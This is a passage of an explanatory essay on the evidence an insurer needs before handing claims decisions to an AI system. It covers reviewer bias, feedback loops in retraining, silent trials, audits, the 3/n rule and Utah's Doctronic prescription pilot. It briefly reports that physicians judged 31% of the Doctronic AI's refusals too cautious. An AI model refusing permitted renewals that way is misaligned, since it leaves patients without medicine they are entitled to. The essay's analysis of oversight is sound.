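Handwritten invoices might meet the condition. The new version gets 190 of those 200 claims right, while the reviewer working alone gets 160 right. If the system goes down for a day, most of these claims can wait. If an update makes it worse at reading handwriting, the supplier may be able to restore the previous version. For claims that can't wait, such as those for urgent treatment, the insurer could keep two of its 20 reviewers in practice and let the other 18 lose the skill. It would then have to train replacements before those two retire.

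The condition is stricter than it sounds, because a system fails whenever it gives a wrong answer, not only when it goes down, and the reviewer needs the skill to notice wrong answers. If an insurer lets its reviewers forget how to assess a type of claim, it can't keep treating their approval as a check on those claims. It has to accept the system's error rate or find another check. Storm claims don't meet the condition, since the insurer relies on the reviewer to decide all 150.

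## What evidence would justify handing over more of the decision?

Before an insurer stops requiring a reviewer's approval on some type of claim, it needs to know how often the system is right on those claims by itself. Its records of how often the reviewer accepted the system's answers are a flawed test of this. The reviewer saw each answer before deciding, so the system's answers partly influenced the decisions used to check them.

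The reviewer who corrects 60 of the system's 150 errors and overturns 34 of its 850 right answers accepts 816 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so the final decision matches the system's answer on 906 of 1,000 claims. If the insurer treated the final decisions as correct, it would put the system's accuracy at 90.6% instead of 85%. If the reviewer accepted every answer without reading it, the insurer would put the accuracy at 100%.

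*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, they read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. The researchers treated the majority view of five people as correct and scored GPT-4's choices against it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same GPT-4 choices scored 0.47 against people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

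The themes are a matter of interpretation, so 0.47 isn't GPT-4's true accuracy either. Some of its suggestions may have been themes that people had missed. But the higher score doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to the quality of GPT-4's suggestions.

### When a system learns from its own errors

The damage lasts longer if the insurer sends its final decisions to the supplier as training data. The data then include 90 of the system's errors marked as correct, and training on them teaches the next version to repeat them. The final decisions look like better training data than the ones the reviewer would make alone because more of them are right (876 instead of 800), but most of their errors are ones the system already makes.

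*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies this loop in medicine. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records.

The simulation updated the model yearly up to 2019, using about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation had probability p of changing the recorded outcome to a death. Usually p was 1, the worst case. For the claims reviewer, who accepts 90 of 150 errors, p would be 0.6.

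The models got worse over the years, but Adam and colleagues warn that a model in this position can appear stable or even appear to improve when a hospital checks it against the hospital's own records. When the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, complex models deteriorated faster because they could fit the false records more closely. Setting the alarm threshold for the best initial score produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold cut this to 9% and gave better long-term results.

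Retraining without any case that the model had predicted as a death protected the hospital model best. The claims supplier could likewise leave out the 250 claims that the system recommended refusing, but it would lose 150 justified refusals along with the 100 wrong ones. Having people correct errors also helped. Lowering p to 0.5 helped more than halving the false-alarm rate by moving the threshold. These results come from simulations without real doctors, so they show how the loop works but not how fast it would run in a hospital.

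When a system is retrained partly on its own outputs, its average accuracy can rise while one of its biases gets worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports simulations in which an image classifier was retrained over 90 rounds, partly on its own labels. Its accuracy rose by 2.4% when it had supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when it had supplied 80%, because the training set grew tenfold. Its bias towards answering "dog" got worse over the same rounds. A supplier of a claims system could therefore truthfully report that every version was more accurate than the last, even if one kind of wrong refusal was becoming more common.

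Correct predictions can also make the records misleading. If a risk score leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that replacing a score with one trained on such outcomes makes the new score miscalibrated.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Real outcomes would be a better test than the reviewer's decisions, but the insurer often sees them for only one of the two options. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with defendants awaiting trial. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them.

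In the earlier example, the claims system recommends 750 payments, of which 700 are right, and 250 refusals, of which 150 are right. If the insurer follows every recommendation and later inspects the repairs it paid for, it learns that 700 payments were right but learns nothing about the refusals, which contain two thirds of the errors. Based on those inspections alone, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% (if every refusal was wrong) to 95% (if every refusal was right).

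The insurer might try to fill the gap with similar claims it paid in the past. But reviewers may have paid those claims for reasons not in the file, such as a convincing phone call, and the refused claims may have had no such reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty with judges, who may know things about a defendant that the algorithm does not. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some kinds of case may never produce an outcome. If reviewers always refuse claims without a receipt, the insurer cannot learn from its records how many of those claims were genuine.

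An insurer can investigate a random sample of its refusals, or pay a few claims that it would normally refuse. If it paid 20 such claims at random, about 12 would be claims it didn't owe. The insurer can afford that, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

### Four better tests and their costs

**Silent trials.** The system answers each new claim, but the reviewer decides as usual without seeing its answers. The insurer then compares the two sets of decisions. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the researchers corrected for these shifts, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

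The main drawback of a silent trial is how long it takes. Among hospital groups that introduced AI to predict when patients would deteriorate, silent evaluations took 4.4 months on average and ranged from two weeks to ten months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. A claims supplier that updates its system every few months might replace the version being tested before the trial ended. The insurer also goes without the system's help during the trial, which in the example means 76 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 claims. And because hidden answers can't influence anyone, a silent trial can't detect error amplification.

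**Blind judgments on a random sample.** If the system is already in use, the insurer can hide the system's answers on a random 100 of the 1,000 claims until the reviewer has decided. Adam and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors record their opinion for a random fraction of patients, both before and immediately after seeing a prediction. At ten minutes each, 100 claims take about 17 hours.

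Blind agreement still doesn't measure accuracy. When the reviewer and the system share 60 errors, they agree on 770 of 1,000 claims. If a senior colleague settles the 230 disagreements correctly, the system is right on 140 of them. It is therefore right on 850 claims in total, because 60 of the 770 agreements are wrong. Counting only the agreements understates its accuracy, while adding the 140 to all 770 gives 910, which overstates it. The insurer has to check some of the agreements too, because settling the disagreements doesn't reveal shared errors.

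**Delayed outcomes.** An appeal, a court ruling or a final repair bill can show which answer was right without relying on anyone's opinion at the time. These outcomes arrive late, and appeals reveal wrong refusals but not wrong payments. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials can measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. The insurer could use the garage's final bill, which might arrive in six weeks, instead of an appeal that takes a year. It would first have to check on old claims that the bill and the appeal usually agree.

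**Audits of accepted claims.** A senior colleague investigates a random sample of the claims on which the reviewer accepted the system's answer, without knowing what that answer was. About one in ten of the 906 accepted answers is wrong, so an audit of 100 should find about ten errors. If each investigation takes an hour, that is ten hours per error. To estimate the system's overall accuracy, the insurer has to audit some overridden claims as well and weight the results:

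system's accuracy = share accepted × accuracy on accepted claims + share overridden × accuracy on overridden claims

With the example's figures, this is 0.906 × 90.1% + 0.094 × 36.2%, which gives the correct answer of 85%. An audit costs more per claim than the other three tests, but it is the only one that directly checks for errors that both the reviewer and the system have missed. An insurer could limit the cost by auditing only the types of claim it is considering handing over.

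### How many clean cases are enough?

For errors that do serious harm, such as refusing urgent treatment, the insurer will want to see none at all in its tests. A clean record can still be luck. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n

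The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table also shows how the bound changes if the test finds one serious error, or if the person checking notices only 40% of serious errors, the rate at which the reviewer above catches ordinary errors.

| Cases checked | No serious error | One serious error | None noticed, but the checker catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | Below about 15% | Below about 24% |
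| 300 | Below 1% | Below 1.6% | Below 2.5% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.16% | Below 0.25% |

In the example from the beginning, the system wrongly refuses urgent treatment in 10 of 1,000 claims. At that rate, it would have a 37% chance of making no such mistake in a test of 100 claims, and a 5% chance in a test of 300.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will handle later. Three hundred claims from the same storm provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated claims. Even a low bound can allow many errors when the system makes many decisions. With a bound of 0.1%, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year could still have up to 100 serious errors.

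### One category at a time

The updated system from the earlier example gets 90% of all claims right but only 53% of storm claims. An insurer that relied on the average would hand over the storm claims along with the rest. Schroeder and colleagues' scores also varied widely, from 0.13 to 0.81 on individual themes, with an average of 0.47.

Testing each category separately takes many more cases. If 300 clean claims are spread evenly over ten categories, each has 30, which is enough to support an error rate below 10% but not below 1%. Storm claims make up 15% of the total, so the insurer would have to wait for 2,000 claims to get 300 about storms. It can hand over the common categories first and keep the reviewer on the rare ones.

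Utah is trying out a staged handover with prescription renewals. Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), an AI system made by the company Doctronic interviews patients and decides whether to renew any of 192 common drugs. It can't start new prescriptions or renew controlled substances, and it passes complicated cases to a physician. The agreement has three phases:

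- Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- They review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

By the 3/n rule, 250 patients without a serious error would support an error rate below 1.2% for all the drugs together, and another 1,000 without one would support a rate below 0.3%. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly, each class would have about 28, enough to support only a rate below 11% for blood thinners or heart drugs. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category, which would be a much stronger test, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients.

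In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Physicians also thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious. A state spokesperson told Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic's data from before the launch had shown agreement with doctors in more than 99% of cases.

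All of these figures measure agreement between the AI and physicians who worked for Doctronic. The physicians judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have approved the renewal without knowing about it either. Utah has begun an independent review, which would be most useful if its doctors questioned some patients themselves.

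### What an update does to the evidence

Clean cases are evidence only about the version that handled them, so 3,000 clean claims with the old version don't support "below 0.1%" for the new one. Even a small adjustment can matter. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. That may well be sensible, but the earlier version would have refused those additional renewals, so its record of safe approvals would be little evidence that they are safe.

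The insurer doesn't always have to restart its testing when a new version arrives. If it has 3,000 old claims with settled answers, it can run the new version on all of them in an afternoon. Suppose the old version was right on every claim and the new version gives a different answer on 50. Those 50 are new errors, and the other 2,950 answers are still right. The test is fair only if the supplier hasn't trained the system on these claims and they still resemble the ones coming in.

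Medical regulators have had to decide how much new evidence each update to an AI device needs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices that use AI to submit a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, dated 18 August 2025, replaced a version from December 2024 (Yoo, 2025). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to market the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

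An insurer could ask its supplier for a similar plan. The plan might require the supplier to retrain the system on new invoices every quarter, test each version on at least 300 settled claims of every type, and withhold any version whose accuracy on any type falls by more than two percentage points. The main advantage is that both sides agree on the pass mark before seeing the results. But such a plan covers only changes to the product, so the insurer still has to decide how much reviewing its staff should do after each change.

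### Hand over sooner, or wait?

The argument for handing over sooner is that a human check can do harm. When the system got 950 of 1,000 claims right, the reviewer in the earlier example lowered the total to 932 by overturning more right answers than wrong ones. Until the insurer hands over those decisions, customers get 18 fewer correct ones per 1,000 claims. To justify handing over sooner, the insurer has to show that the reviewer lowers accuracy on that type of claim, measured against correct answers that don't come from the reviewer's own assisted decisions.

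The evidence also has to account for rare, severe errors. Suppose a serious error does a hundred times the harm of an ordinary one, and the reviewer would catch 40% of serious errors. The reviewer then prevents more harm than they cause if the system makes more than one serious error in about 2,200 claims. Ruling out a rate that high requires about 6,700 fully checked claims with no serious errors. Few insurers could collect that many claims for urgent treatment before the system's next update. For dented cars, where hardly any errors are severe, a few hundred claims could be enough.

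In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's pilot, worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. The reply says that the AI must show "consistent safety" before physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. This addresses the board's worry about the first phase, but not the later ones. The pilot agreement lists the AI's rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no pass mark beside it.

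Doctronic argues for automation on the grounds that slow prescription renewals leave people without medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Those figures are evidence of a large problem, but they don't show that Doctronic's system reduces it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Patients can already use the AI while physicians approve its renewals, so postponing full automation harms them only through the delay and cost that physician approval adds, which Doctronic would need to measure.

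People who want to wait also need evidence. If they argue that rare errors are too dangerous, they should show that the reviewer catches such errors, for example by placing old claims with known serious errors among the reviewer's ordinary work. They should also say what evidence would persuade them to stop waiting. A year of audits and blind judgments could settle the question for at least the common types of claim, whereas another year of assisted approvals would mostly add to the same misleading agreement rate.

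Accountability is a separate reason to wait, because a customer harmed by a wrong decision needs someone who can explain it, correct it and answer for it. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI. Such insurance can compensate a patient, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop the system. A reviewer who approves hundreds of insurance claims a day without time to read them doesn't provide much accountability either. An insurer could instead make a named manager responsible for each category of claims it hands over to the AI, and give every customer the right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

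That manager would need to keep auditing the system. If it settled 650 claims a month and the insurer checked 5% to 10% of them, as in the last phase of Utah's agreement, the insurer would check 33 to 65 claims a month. One month with no errors found would show only that the error rate was below 9% with 33 checks, or below 5% with 65. At 33 checks a month, it would take about nine months with no errors found and no updates to the system to support a rate below 1%. The manager should therefore decide in advance which findings would bring the reviewer back, and a single wrongful refusal of urgent treatment should probably be one of them.
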